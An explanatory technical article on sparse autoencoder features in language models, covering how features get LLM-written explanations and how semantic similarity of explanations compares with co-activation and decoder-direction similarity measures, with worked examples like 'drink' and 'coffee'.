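# What model features mean and how they behave: semantic and functional similarity in judging feature explanations

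## Features, their explanations and their activations

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token (2,304 of them in Google's Gemma-2-2B), called activations, which it uses to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how such networks compute, want to know what these numbers represent. Reading them one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of many neurons.

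A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to separate a model's activations into their components. The units it learns are called features, and a language model usually writes a short explanation of each one. Researchers can judge whether two features are alike by comparing their explanations or by comparing when they fire, but the two methods sometimes give different results.

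### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activation vector x for one token and computes one number for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a direction and b_i an offset, both learned in training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The number f_i(x) is the feature's activation on that token. If it is above zero, the feature fires. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the features that fired:

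x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

The vector d_i is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. An SAE has far more features than x has entries, so it could rebuild x in many different ways. Training favours those that use few features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this by minimising the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖, on the total activation. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because the network could otherwise make the penalty almost zero by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Some later designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

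Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the others fired most strongly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

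A feature (some papers call it a latent) is one learned unit with an activation on each token and a direction it writes. The SAE doesn't name its features. In the sentence "She drinks coffee every morning", one feature might fire on "drinks" and another on "coffee", but the SAE supplies only an index number and an activation for each.

### How a feature gets its explanation

The usual method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Others applied it to SAE features, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of SAE interpretability still build on it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source version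 whose steps are typical.

They first ran ten million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, in pieces of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active. They marked the tokens it fired on, listed the strength of each activation after the excerpt, and asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to describe concisely what the excerpts had in common. One feature fired in phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its explanation described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

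A feature's explanation depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. Many researchers show it only the texts on which the feature activates most strongly. For instance, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) searched 100,000 texts and used the ten strongest segments for each feature. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations made this way are short and specific but fit the weaker activations badly. Excerpts drawn from the full range of strengths gave explanations that fit more of the activations, though some were so broad that they conveyed little. For the bridge feature, the top excerpts would yield "the Golden Gate Bridge", which is accurate about the strongest activations but leaves out the other landmarks.

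Short excerpts can also leave out the context a feature depends on. A feature that depends on something fifty tokens back will look arbitrary in a 32-token window, and Paulo and colleagues expected their method to describe such features poorly.

### Testing the explanation on other text

An explanation written from a few dozen excerpts is a guess, so the next step is to see whether it predicts the feature's activations on text the explainer did not see. A second language model, the scorer, usually does the predicting. Four tests are common:

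- Simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced: the scorer receives the explanation and a text and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.
- Detection: the scorer receives whole excerpts, some that activate the feature and some that do not, and uses the explanation to tell them apart.
- Fuzzing: each excerpt has certain tokens highlighted, and the scorer judges whether the highlighting fits the explanation. In some excerpts the highlighted tokens are the wrong ones.
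- Embedding scoring: an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, encodes the explanation and the excerpts. The score measures how well closeness to the explanation separates activating excerpts from the others.

Simulation is the oldest and most expensive of these scoring methods. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, with Llama 70B as the scorer, it costs at least $3,600 per 100,000 features, against $676 for fuzzing and $588 for detection; embedding scoring costs about $50. They also objected that researchers had mostly run simulation on texts where the feature fires, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. They think a good explanation must also describe when the feature does not fire.

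Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the", but only in legal contracts, and its explanation is "the word 'the'". In a fuzzing test, the correct highlights all fall on "the", so the explanation scores well. In a detection test, it is close to useless because nearly every English excerpt contains the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that scores shift a good deal with the corpus and the random draw of excerpts, which is another reason to be cautious about a single score.

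A low score may also mean that the explainer described a clear feature badly, or that the feature has no short description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that tests of this kind don't separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature.

### Meaning and behaviour

All four tests compare a feature's explanation with that feature's own activations. A different sort of question arises with two features: are they alike?

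Two features can be compared by their explanations or by their activations. They are semantically similar if their explanations have similar meanings, though an explanation is a claim about what a feature means and may be wrong, too narrow or too vague. They are functionally similar if their activation records are close. A feature's activation record lists the tokens on which it fired and how strongly, and doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. *SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini et al., 2025) compares the two kinds of similarity and uses them to build a score for explanations that rewards agreement between them.

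However, the record of a feature's activations depends on the text used to collect it, so a feature that looks dead in one corpus can fire alongside many others in another. Paulo and colleagues studied SAEs with 131,000 features per layer on Gemma 2 9B and found that 15% of the features never fired in their main sample of ten million tokens. When they switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAEs' training data, the figure dropped to 1%.

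### Three things that papers call "function"

Mercorio and colleagues define a feature's functional behaviour as how often it fires together with other features. They count two features as firing together if both are active in the same chunk of 256 tokens, even if one is active at the start of a paragraph and the other at the end. They take frequent joint firing as a sign that two features are related in what the model does. That is a reasonable guess, but the counts are correlations and involve no experiment on the model.

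Elsewhere, "function" means a feature's effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues distinguished the claim that a concept is reliably present when a feature fires from the claim that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts on which it fires have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. To capture such cases, they devised intervention scoring, which measures how much manipulating a feature makes its explanation easier to guess from the text the model generates. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. Some features that look uninterpretable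 from the contexts in which they fire may therefore be easier to describe by their effects.

Researchers can also study a feature's role in the model's weights without running any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions: an encoder direction that reads from the model's internal state and a decoder direction that writes back into it. They compare the encoder direction with the model's input vocabulary to find which tokens tend to activate the feature, and the decoder direction with the output vocabulary to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. They also check how the decoder direction affects attention in the next layer, meaning which earlier positions the model draws information from. A feature may steer attention quite precisely without matching any recognisable word in either vocabulary, and a summary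 of its contexts will then miss most of what it does.

A feature's role in the weights can be used to predict its effect on the output, and Liu and Deng tested such predictions by measuring the effect. By their thresholds, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models have decoder directions that point to a coherent cluster of output tokens. They took such features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, set each to zero on a prompt where it was active, and measured the change in the model's score for the token predicted from the weights. Across layers, the change was larger than for a matched comparison feature in 88 to 100% of pairs. The weights are therefore a good guide to the effect of these features, but the test does not cover features whose decoder directions point to no such cluster.

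The literature does not use the word "functional" consistently. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the explanations of two features and rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Their appendix calls this rating a "functional similarity score", while their main text calls it semantic similarity, which is the better name because the comparison does not use activation counts. Two features whose explanations were both about the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags scored 10 out of 10, but that rating does not establish that they fire on the same pages. The abstract of the version published a year later, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, mentions only the similarity of the explanations. Shu and colleagues use "functional metrics" to mean measures of how useful an SAE is in practice, as opposed to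 how well it reconstructs activations and how sparse it is.

Below, functional similarity means similarity of activation records, and causal effect means the change in the model's output when someone removes or strengthens a feature.

### "Drink" and "coffee"

One of the two features in "She drinks coffee every morning" might fire on forms of the verb "drink", and the other on mentions of coffee. If both are explained correctly, their explanations will describe different things, an action and a substance. But people write about drinking coffee all the time, so the two features will often be active in the same passage, though hardly ever on the same token.

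The pair is an illustration, not a measured result. The general pattern comes from Mercorio and colleagues, who give a transitive verb and its direct object as a case where features are functionally correlated but semantically dissimilar.

"Dissimilar" is a matter of degree here. An embedding model would probably place "drink" nearer to "coffee" than to "tax law". But in practice the ranking is usually what matters, and in an SAE with 16,000 features, the ones closest in meaning to "coffee" are likely to be about tea, espresso and cafés. "Drink" could rank far below them in meaning and still be near the top of the list of features that fire in the same passages as "coffee".

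A check based only on meaning would miss the real regularity in when the coffee feature and the drinking feature are active. A check that assumes meaning and behaviour match may instead mark down a correct explanation of the coffee feature, because the feature is often active alongside a verb that the explanation does not resemble. Rewriting the explanation as "coffee, and people drinking things" to raise its score would make it less accurate. Mercorio and colleagues accept that their own score can penalise correct explanations in this way, and attribute some of the noise in their results to such pairs.

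## How closeness in meaning and in behaviour is measured

Researchers usually compare explanations by turning each text into a vector and comparing the vectors. To compare activation records, which are lists of numbers, they count how often two features fire together or multiply their activations. The literature has about ten formulas for doing this, and a pair of features can rank near the top under one formula and near the bottom under another.

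### Comparing two explanations

An embedding model turns the explanation of feature i into a vector a_i, often with around a thousand entries. The semantic similarity of features i and j is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a_i, a_j) = (a_i · a_j) / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖)

The cosine similarity of two explanations' embeddings is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mercorio and colleagues compute it for every pair of features in an SAE. This takes little compute, since 16,000 explanations need only 16,000 embeddings, and comparing the 128 million pairs then only requires multiplying vectors.

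Researchers can instead show both explanations to a language model and ask it to rate their similarity, as Song and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. This requires a separate call for every pair, so it suits a small sample better than a whole dictionary. However, the prompt can specify what counts as similar, whereas cosine similarity combines topic, phrasing and level of detail into one number without letting researchers choose how much each counts.

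Both methods start from the explanation, so they miss whatever the explainer left out. Explainers usually drop activation strength first. For example, "The Golden Gate Bridge and other landmarks" doesn't indicate how much more strongly the feature fires on the bridge. Explainers can also omit position. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe a group of features in GPT-2 small that fire at different distances into the last part of a web address. If an explainer wrote "characters in web addresses" for each of them, their semantic similarity would be a perfect 1. If the explainer never saw some of the contexts in which a feature fires, comparing explanations can't recover them.

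The wording of explanations can also distort measures of semantic similarity. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small and followed a feature for panic through six of them. Its activations hardly changed from one layer to the next, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step. But GPT-3.5 had explained each version separately, and its explanations ranged from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". An embedding model would place those two explanations some distance apart, and nearly all of that distance would come from the explainer rather than the feature.

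Stock phrases probably have the opposite effect. Many of the explanations that Balcells and colleagues list begin with "phrases related to" or "words related to", and this shared wording may raise the cosine between explanations of unrelated features.

The choice of embedding model also matters. Mercorio and colleagues tried several in their alignment score and compared each version with human ratings of the explanations. The correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.66 on Gemma-2-9b and from 0.45 to 0.56 on Llama-3.1-8b. The embedding model's size made little difference, but on Llama, giving the same 8-billion-parameter embedding model an instruction meant for search queries raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.56. These correlations are for the finished score, so they show only indirectly how much the individual cosines changed.

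Cosines from different embedding models aren't on the same scale. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for features that fire together but have unrelated explanations. In one test, they counted explanations as unrelated if their cosine was below 0.2. That cut-off is specific to the OpenAI embedding model they used, and with another model the same pairs might all score 0.4. Ranking neighbours by cosine avoids the problem of scale, though the order can still change from model to model.

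### The table of joint activity

Most functional measures start from a 2×2 table. Researchers divide a corpus into places, which may be tokens, passages or documents, and record for each place whether each of the two features is active. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages, the "drink" feature is active in 200 of them, the "coffee" feature in 150, and both in 90:

| | "Coffee" active | "Coffee" inactive | Total |
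|---|---|---|---|
| "Drink" active | a = 90 | b = 110 | 200 |
| "Drink" inactive | c = 60 | d = 9,740 | 9,800 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Mercorio and colleagues use the phi coefficient, which they took over from Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*:

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d))

Phi for "drink" and "coffee" is (90 × 9,740 − 110 × 60) / √(200 × 9,800 × 150 × 9,850), or about 0.51. Phi is +1 if two features are active in exactly the same passages, 0 if they are statistically independent, and −1 if each is active exactly where the other is not.

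Jaccard similarity leaves out the passages where neither feature is active:

Jaccard = a / (a + b + c) = 90 / 260 ≈ 0.35

Phi and Jaccard are symmetric, so swapping the two features doesn't change them, but conditional frequencies depend on the order. "Coffee" is active in 90 of the 200 "drink" passages, so P(coffee given drink) is 0.45, while P(drink given coffee) is 90/150, or 0.60. Balcells and colleagues use both frequencies for a feature in one layer (upstream) and a feature in the next (downstream). Sufficiency is how often the downstream feature fires when the upstream one does, and necessity is how often the upstream feature fires when the downstream one does. If "drink" were upstream of "coffee", its sufficiency would be 0.45 and its necessity 0.60. Although the names come from logic, both measures are frequencies, so a necessity of 0.99 does not establish that the downstream feature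 depends on the upstream one.

Another approach is to compare the overlap with what chance would produce. If the two features were independent, they would share 2% × 1.5% of the passages, which is 3 out of 10,000. They share 90, or 30 times as many. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

PMI = log( p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j)) )

Here p(i,j) is the share of passages in which both features are active, and p(i) and p(j) are the shares in which feature i and feature j are active, whether or not the other is. With natural logarithms, the PMI of "drink" and "coffee" is about 3.4. Jiang and colleagues use a normalised version, NPMI, which divides PMI by −log p(i,j) so it lies between −1 and +1. The NPMI of "drink" and "coffee" is 0.72.

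Li and colleagues also tried three other measures that need only the same four counts. The Dice score, 2a / (2a + b + c), always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides a by the count of the rarer feature, which makes it the larger of the two conditional frequencies. The simple matching coefficient, (a + d) / (a + b + c + d), is the share of passages where the two features are both active or both inactive.

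### Rare and common features

Two more invented pairs of features show how much these measures depend on base rates, meaning how often each feature is active. The first pair consists of two rare features, each active in only 2 of the 10,000 passages, with one passage in common. The second pairs the "coffee" feature with one for ordinary English prose, which is active in 5,000 passages, including all 150 coffee passages.

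| Measure | "Drink" and "coffee" | Two rare features | "Coffee" and ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Dice | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Joint activity relative to chance | 30 times | 2,500 times | 2 times |
| NPMI | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The rare pair shares only one passage, yet its phi is almost the same as that of "drink" and "coffee", and its NPMI is higher. The probability that any particular pair this rare would share a passage by chance is about 0.0004. But an SAE with 16,000 features has 128 million pairs, so if all its features were this rare and independent of one another, about 50,000 pairs would share a passage. A list of the pairs with the highest NPMI can therefore be filled with coincidences unless the researcher also sets a minimum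 count.

Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint activations might be spurious, and this problem seems common. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, at least 96% of feature pairs had ten or fewer joint activations in a sample of 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the figure was still 86%. They settled on 10 million after a run with 100 million changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average. But that average is weak evidence that correlations for rare features are stable, because most correlations are close to zero in both samples and so can differ little between them.

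The "coffee" and ordinary prose features show the opposite problem. Every coffee passage is also a prose passage, so the overlap coefficient is 1, but phi is only 0.12, the highest value possible for two features with these base rates. Jaccard is even lower. Whether the pair should count as functionally similar depends on the question. The prose feature doesn't help distinguish coffee passages from other English text, which is a good reason to prefer a low score. But conditional frequencies are more useful than phi for finding general features that contain more specific ones, because phi can be low even when every passage with the specific feature also has the general one.

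Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard because a few of the features they studied were active on a very large share of tokens. Raw counts would make these features seem connected to almost everything.

Simple matching is the least useful of these measures for SAEs. Two independent features that were active as often as "drink" and "coffee" would score about 0.97, while the real pair scores 0.98, because nearly all the agreement comes from passages where neither feature is active.

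Phi also barely distinguishes rare features that never occur together from rare features that are independent. If "drink" and "coffee" never shared a passage, their phi would be −0.02, while independent features have a phi of 0.

### Thresholds and strength

The 2×2 table treats a feature as either on or off, so it needs a threshold for what counts as on. A threshold of zero would include weak activations, which are often noisy. Li and colleagues required an activation above 1, and Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 for GPT-2 small. Balcells and colleagues objected to fixed thresholds because features differ widely in their maximum activation, so one feature may never reach a threshold that another nearly always exceeds. They counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum. This accounts for differences in scale but makes the result depend on the feature's single strongest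 activation in the sample.

The activation threshold can change phi a lot. Suppose the drink feature fires only weakly in 80 of its 200 passages, and the coffee feature also fires in 50 of those 80. Raising the threshold to remove the weak activations leaves the drink feature active in 120 passages, 40 of them shared with the coffee feature, and lowers phi from 0.51 to 0.29.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, fit the threshold to labelled data. To test whether an SAE had learned known categories such as cities and biological species, they picked the feature and threshold that best matched each category's labels on one set of texts, then reported the match on a separate set. They measured the match between feature and human label with F1, which is the same as the Dice score. They could fit the threshold because the labels gave them a correct answer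 to match. There is no such answer when comparing two unlabelled features, so choosing the threshold that gives the highest similarity would inflate the result.

Other measures use the activations themselves and avoid thresholds altogether. Pearson correlation is

r = (E[f_i f_j] − E[f_i] E[f_j]) / (σ_i σ_j)

where E is the average over all tokens and σ is a feature's standard deviation. If every activation is 0 or 1, this is exactly phi. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a version that does not subtract the averages, which they call uncentred co-activation:

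ρ = E[f_i f_j] / √(E[f_i²] E[f_j²])

ρ is also a cosine, taken between two features' activation records, each treated as a vector with one entry per token. SAE activations are never negative, so ρ lies between 0 and 1. Pearson correlation is the same cosine after subtracting each feature's average activation, which makes little difference for rare features. If "drink" and "coffee" had an activation of 1 in every passage where they were active, ρ would be 0.52 and phi, the Pearson correlation for on/off data, would be 0.51. The difference is large for common features. Two independent features that are each on for half of all tokens have a Pearson correlation of 0 and a ρ of 0.5.

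Two features can look identical when we count the tokens they fire on but dissimilar when we account for activation strength. Suppose two features fire only on the same two tokens, one with activations of 10 and 1 and the other with 1 and 10. Their Jaccard similarity is 1, but their ρ is (10 + 10) / 101, or about 0.2, because each is strong where the other is weak. Accounting for strength also means that one token on which both features are extremely active can outweigh hundreds on which only one of them fires.

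### The counting window

So far the places counted have been passages. Counting by token instead, with the same text, model and SAE, makes the measured relation between "drink" and "coffee" disappear. The two words never occupy the same token, so if each feature fires only on its own word, a is zero and Jaccard falls from 0.35 to 0. If the passages are 256 tokens long and each feature fires once in every passage where it is active, phi falls from 0.51 to −0.00007.

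In a real model the overlap might not be exactly zero. The model has already processed "drinks" by the time it reaches "coffee", so a feature for drinking could still be active on the object. How often that happens would depend on the layer and the feature.

Clarke and colleagues count by token because they wanted to know whether researchers can interpret one feature without regard to the others active on the same token. Mercorio and colleagues use the same 256-token chunks as Li and colleagues, who chose this coarse resolution to pick up features active in the same document, not just on the same token. Li and colleagues used at most four chunks from each of 50,000 documents. Jiang and colleagues count by document. They take each feature's highest activation in a text of up to 2,048 tokens, then record whether the feature was present.

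Counting co-occurrence by token finds features that describe the same word in different ways, while counting by passage finds features that belong to the same topic or kind of text. "Drink" and "coffee" are related only in the passage sense. Both counts are valid, but a phi of 0.5 is evidence of something different in each, so readers need to know which window a paper used in order to interpret its co-occurrence figures.

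A wider window also raises every base rate. If firings are scattered at random, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will be active in about 2.5% of 256-token chunks and 18.5% of 2,048-token documents. A feature that fires on one token in 100 will be active in 92% of the chunks, which makes it almost indistinguishable at that resolution from a feature that is always on. Real features tend to fire in clusters, which lowers these percentages, but they still rise as the window widens.

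Clarke and colleagues also found that many features in Gemma-2-2b seemed strongly connected because they all fired on the special marker that opens every text. They left such markers out of their counts for that model. A passage count has the same weakness in the first chunk of every document, where all the features that fire on the marker will appear to fire together.

Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether the choice of corpus also matters, using five SAEs they had trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small model of children's stories. The SAEs shared training data but had different random starting points. The researchers matched the features of each pair of SAEs as closely as they could, then averaged the remaining mismatch, 2(1 − ρ), over the features, giving more weight to those that fire more strongly. The average was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about family.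 Only about a third of this small gap came from changes in ρ, and the rest came from differences in how strongly features fired on the two topics. In three larger models with ten SAEs each, the difference between topics could not be distinguished from zero. The topic can shift activation similarity, but in these tests it mattered much less than the choice of window does for "drink" and "coffee".

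### What the explanations predict

Jiang and colleagues also measured whether the things described in two features' explanations occur together, rather than whether the features fire together. After finding two features with a high NPMI, they wrote a new explanation for each and had a language model judge which texts in a sample contained what each explanation described. They then recalculated NPMI from those judgments.

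Explanations can be checked by comparing how often two features fire together with how often the things in their explanations occur together. If the coffee and drinking features have a high NPMI, and texts about coffee also tend to be about drinking, the explanations can account for why the features fire together even though they don't resemble each other. If the features fire together but the things in their explanations don't occur together, at least one explanation is probably missing something. The language model's judgments can be wrong, and having it read a sample of texts for every pair takes far more compute than calculating a cosine.

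### Comparing decoder directions

A third way to compare two features uses neither their explanations nor any text. It takes the cosine between their decoder directions:

cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The cosine between two features' directions is a geometric measure, so calculating it requires no threshold, window or corpus, although the directions depend on the data used to train the SAE. In a model that represents each token with 2,304 numbers, two random directions will nearly always have a cosine between −0.06 and +0.06, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far above what chance would produce.

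Balcells and colleagues tried using decoder cosine to compare features in different layers, but dropped it after unpromising early results. They noted that the model may organise its activations differently from one layer to the next, so the same direction need not mean the same thing in both. They also objected that the measure ignores the data that passes through the model. Only the second objection applies to two features of the same SAE.

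Peng and colleagues used both decoder cosine and Pearson correlation to match features. They trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models and asked how many features of a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in each of five larger SAEs. When a match required a cosine of at least 0.7, 72.6% of features qualified for Google's gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. When it required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Some of the gap may come from the thresholds, since a cosine of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.7 are not equally demanding, so these results don't show that directions are more stable than activations. The comparison doesn't involve token windows, because an embedding model produces one vector for a whole text.

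### Similar directions without similar activations, and the reverse

The decoder cosine can be computed without any text, but Suvorikova and colleagues prove that it can't stand in for activation similarity in general. They show in Proposition 1 that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity (the uncentred ρ above) is 0, or the reverse, even if the features reconstruct the model's activations without error. They also define a causal similarity, based on how the model's output changes when each feature's contribution is removed, but they don't study the similarity of explanations.

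The proof consists of one construction for each case, and four tokens are enough to follow them.

- **Same direction, no joint activity.** Let g be a direction of length 1, and let the model's activation vectors on the four tokens be 1g, 2g, 3g and 4g. Both features have the decoder direction g. One fires when the multiple of g is 2 or less, so its activations are (1, 2, 0, 0). The other fires when it is above 2, with activations (0, 0, 3, 4). On every token, exactly one of them rebuilds the vector. Their decoder similarity is 1. They never fire together, so ρ is 0.
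- **Perpendicular directions, identical activity.** Let g₁ and g₂ be two directions of length 1 at right angles, and let the activation vectors be 1, 2, 3 and 4 times (g₁ + g₂). One feature writes g₁ and the other writes g₂, and both have activations (1, 2, 3, 4). Together they rebuild every vector. Their decoder similarity is 0, and ρ is 30 / √(30 × 30), which is 1.

The proposition is only about what is possible, and training is unlikely to produce either construction in quite this form. A standard ReLU encoder could not produce the activations (1, 2, 0, 0) on these vectors, because its output follows a straight line wherever it is above zero and so cannot rise from 1 to 2 and then drop to 0 as the input keeps growing. With richer data, though, the encoder could distinguish two groups of tokens by something else in the activation vector.

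Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised case of this kind, in which one SAE has a broad feature and another has several narrow features with the same direction, each active on a separate share of the inputs. The narrow features have a decoder similarity of 1 with one another and an activation similarity of 0. Between the broad feature and a narrow one, ρ is the square root of the narrow one's share of the broad feature's total squared activation. For example, a narrow feature that accounts for a quarter of that total has a ρ of 0.5 with the broad feature.

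The sparsity penalty discourages the construction with perpendicular directions. A single feature pointing halfway between g₁ and g₂ would reconstruct the same vectors with one active feature instead of two, and reduce the penalty on total activation by about 29%. Peng and colleagues make a related point about their own theory, that two underlying features can't be separated using the data if they always occur together. In a well-trained SAE, features that always fire together should therefore rarely have perpendicular directions. The pressure to merge is weaker when the features sometimes fire separately, because a merged feature would poorly reconstruct the tokens where only one of them fires.

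## How far the measures agree across many features

Proposition 1 of Suvorikova and colleagues shows that direction and activation can disagree completely. How often this happens in trained SAEs, and how often either one disagrees with meaning, has to be measured. Several studies have compared two of these measures over thousands of features. Most of them include decoder direction, probably because it takes the least compute.

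### Explanations and decoder directions

Song and colleagues compared the meanings of features with their directions. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model. The SAEs differed only in their random starting points. Features with the same index in the two SAEs don't correspond, so the researchers first had to pair them. They computed the cosine between every decoder direction in one SAE and every direction in the other, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.

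They then sorted the pairs into five groups by cosine. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations and rated their similarity out of 10 for 20 pairs per group:

| Cosine between decoder directions (rounded) | Average rating of explanations | Pairs in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 34 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 311 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 975 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 1,423 |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 13,640 |

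Explanations become more similar as feature directions do, but most of the increase occurs between the last two groups. The top group contains 83% of the pairs and ranges from a moderate cosine similarity to a perfect one, so the jump to an average of 8.28 could happen near a cosine of 0.6 or near 0.9. That average is also based on 20 of 13,640 pairs.

A moderate cosine is a poor guide to whether two explanations will match, because individual pairs can be far from their group's average. In the group with cosines from 0.34 to 0.58, both features in one pair responded to the word "yellow", and GPT-4.1 rated their explanations 9 out of 10. In the same group, a feature for diseases, particularly cancer, was paired with one for scientific terms denoting important issues or processes, and that pair got a 5.

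GPT-4.1 was rating its own writing, which could have raised the scores. For instance, nearly all the explanations that Song and colleagues print begin with "Activates on". But the lowest group averaged 1.71, which suggests that a shared opening was not enough to produce a high score.

Frequency is harder to rule out as a partial cause of the link between direction and meaning. The rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, against 0.96 for the most common. Rare features also give an explainer fewer examples to work from, so their explanations may be less reliable. Song and colleagues grouped the pairs by cosine alone, so frequency could be affecting both direction and meaning.

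Their appendix also describes a strong correlation between decoder cosine and "activation overlap", but the plots behind it show how often each feature fires in its own run. Two features that each fire on one token in a thousand would look perfectly matched on such a plot even if they never fired on the same token, so the correlation is not good evidence of functional similarity.

### Features without a counterpart

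Most pairs with low cosines involve a feature that one SAE learned and the other did not. Such features can be very common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the features in their Pythia-160M SAEs were shared, as were 30% in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

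These figures look much worse than those of Song and colleagues, but the criterion is stricter and the SAEs are larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share fewer features. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the most consistent features for each SAE design. The two groups still disagree about TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than ReLU ones and Song and colleagues found the most stable of seven designs. Peng and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on different collections of text share 26 to 59% of their features, so at least some directions don't depend on the training run or corpus.

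Paulo and Belrose report that shared features tend to have similar explanations, and that features without a counterpart, which they call orphans, are usually paired with a feature of unrelated meaning. They base this on reading examples, without scoring how similar the explanations are. In one pair with a cosine of 0.97, both explanations were about adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair with a cosine of 0.10, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, while the other's explanation described a character or small group of characters inside a longer word.

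The second explanation in that pair had a detection score of 0.56, close to guessing, while the first scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose chose their low-cosine examples for this contrast, to show that an interpretable feature can be missing from another run. Beyond these examples, features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had better explanations on average, so when orphans and their partners seem unrelated in meaning, some of the apparent difference may come from errors in the explanations.

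Both studies paired features by direction and then looked at their explanations. An orphan's closest match in meaning might be another feature in the second SAE with a different direction, and this procedure would never pair the two. The results are therefore good evidence that features with nearly the same direction usually get similar explanations, but much weaker evidence that features with similar explanations have similar directions.

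### Co-firing and decoder directions

Li and colleagues compared features' behaviour with their decoder directions, but did not examine explanations. They took an SAE with 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and computed the similarity of each pair of features from how often both fired within the same 256 tokens. They then used spectral clustering to divide the features into groups, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between groups. They called these groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain, and did not use decoder directions to form them.

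When Li and colleagues divided the features into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third lobe mainly split the prose features into those for short messages and dialogue and those for long scientific papers. To identify these specialities, they ran 10,000 documents of known type through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each chunk of text.

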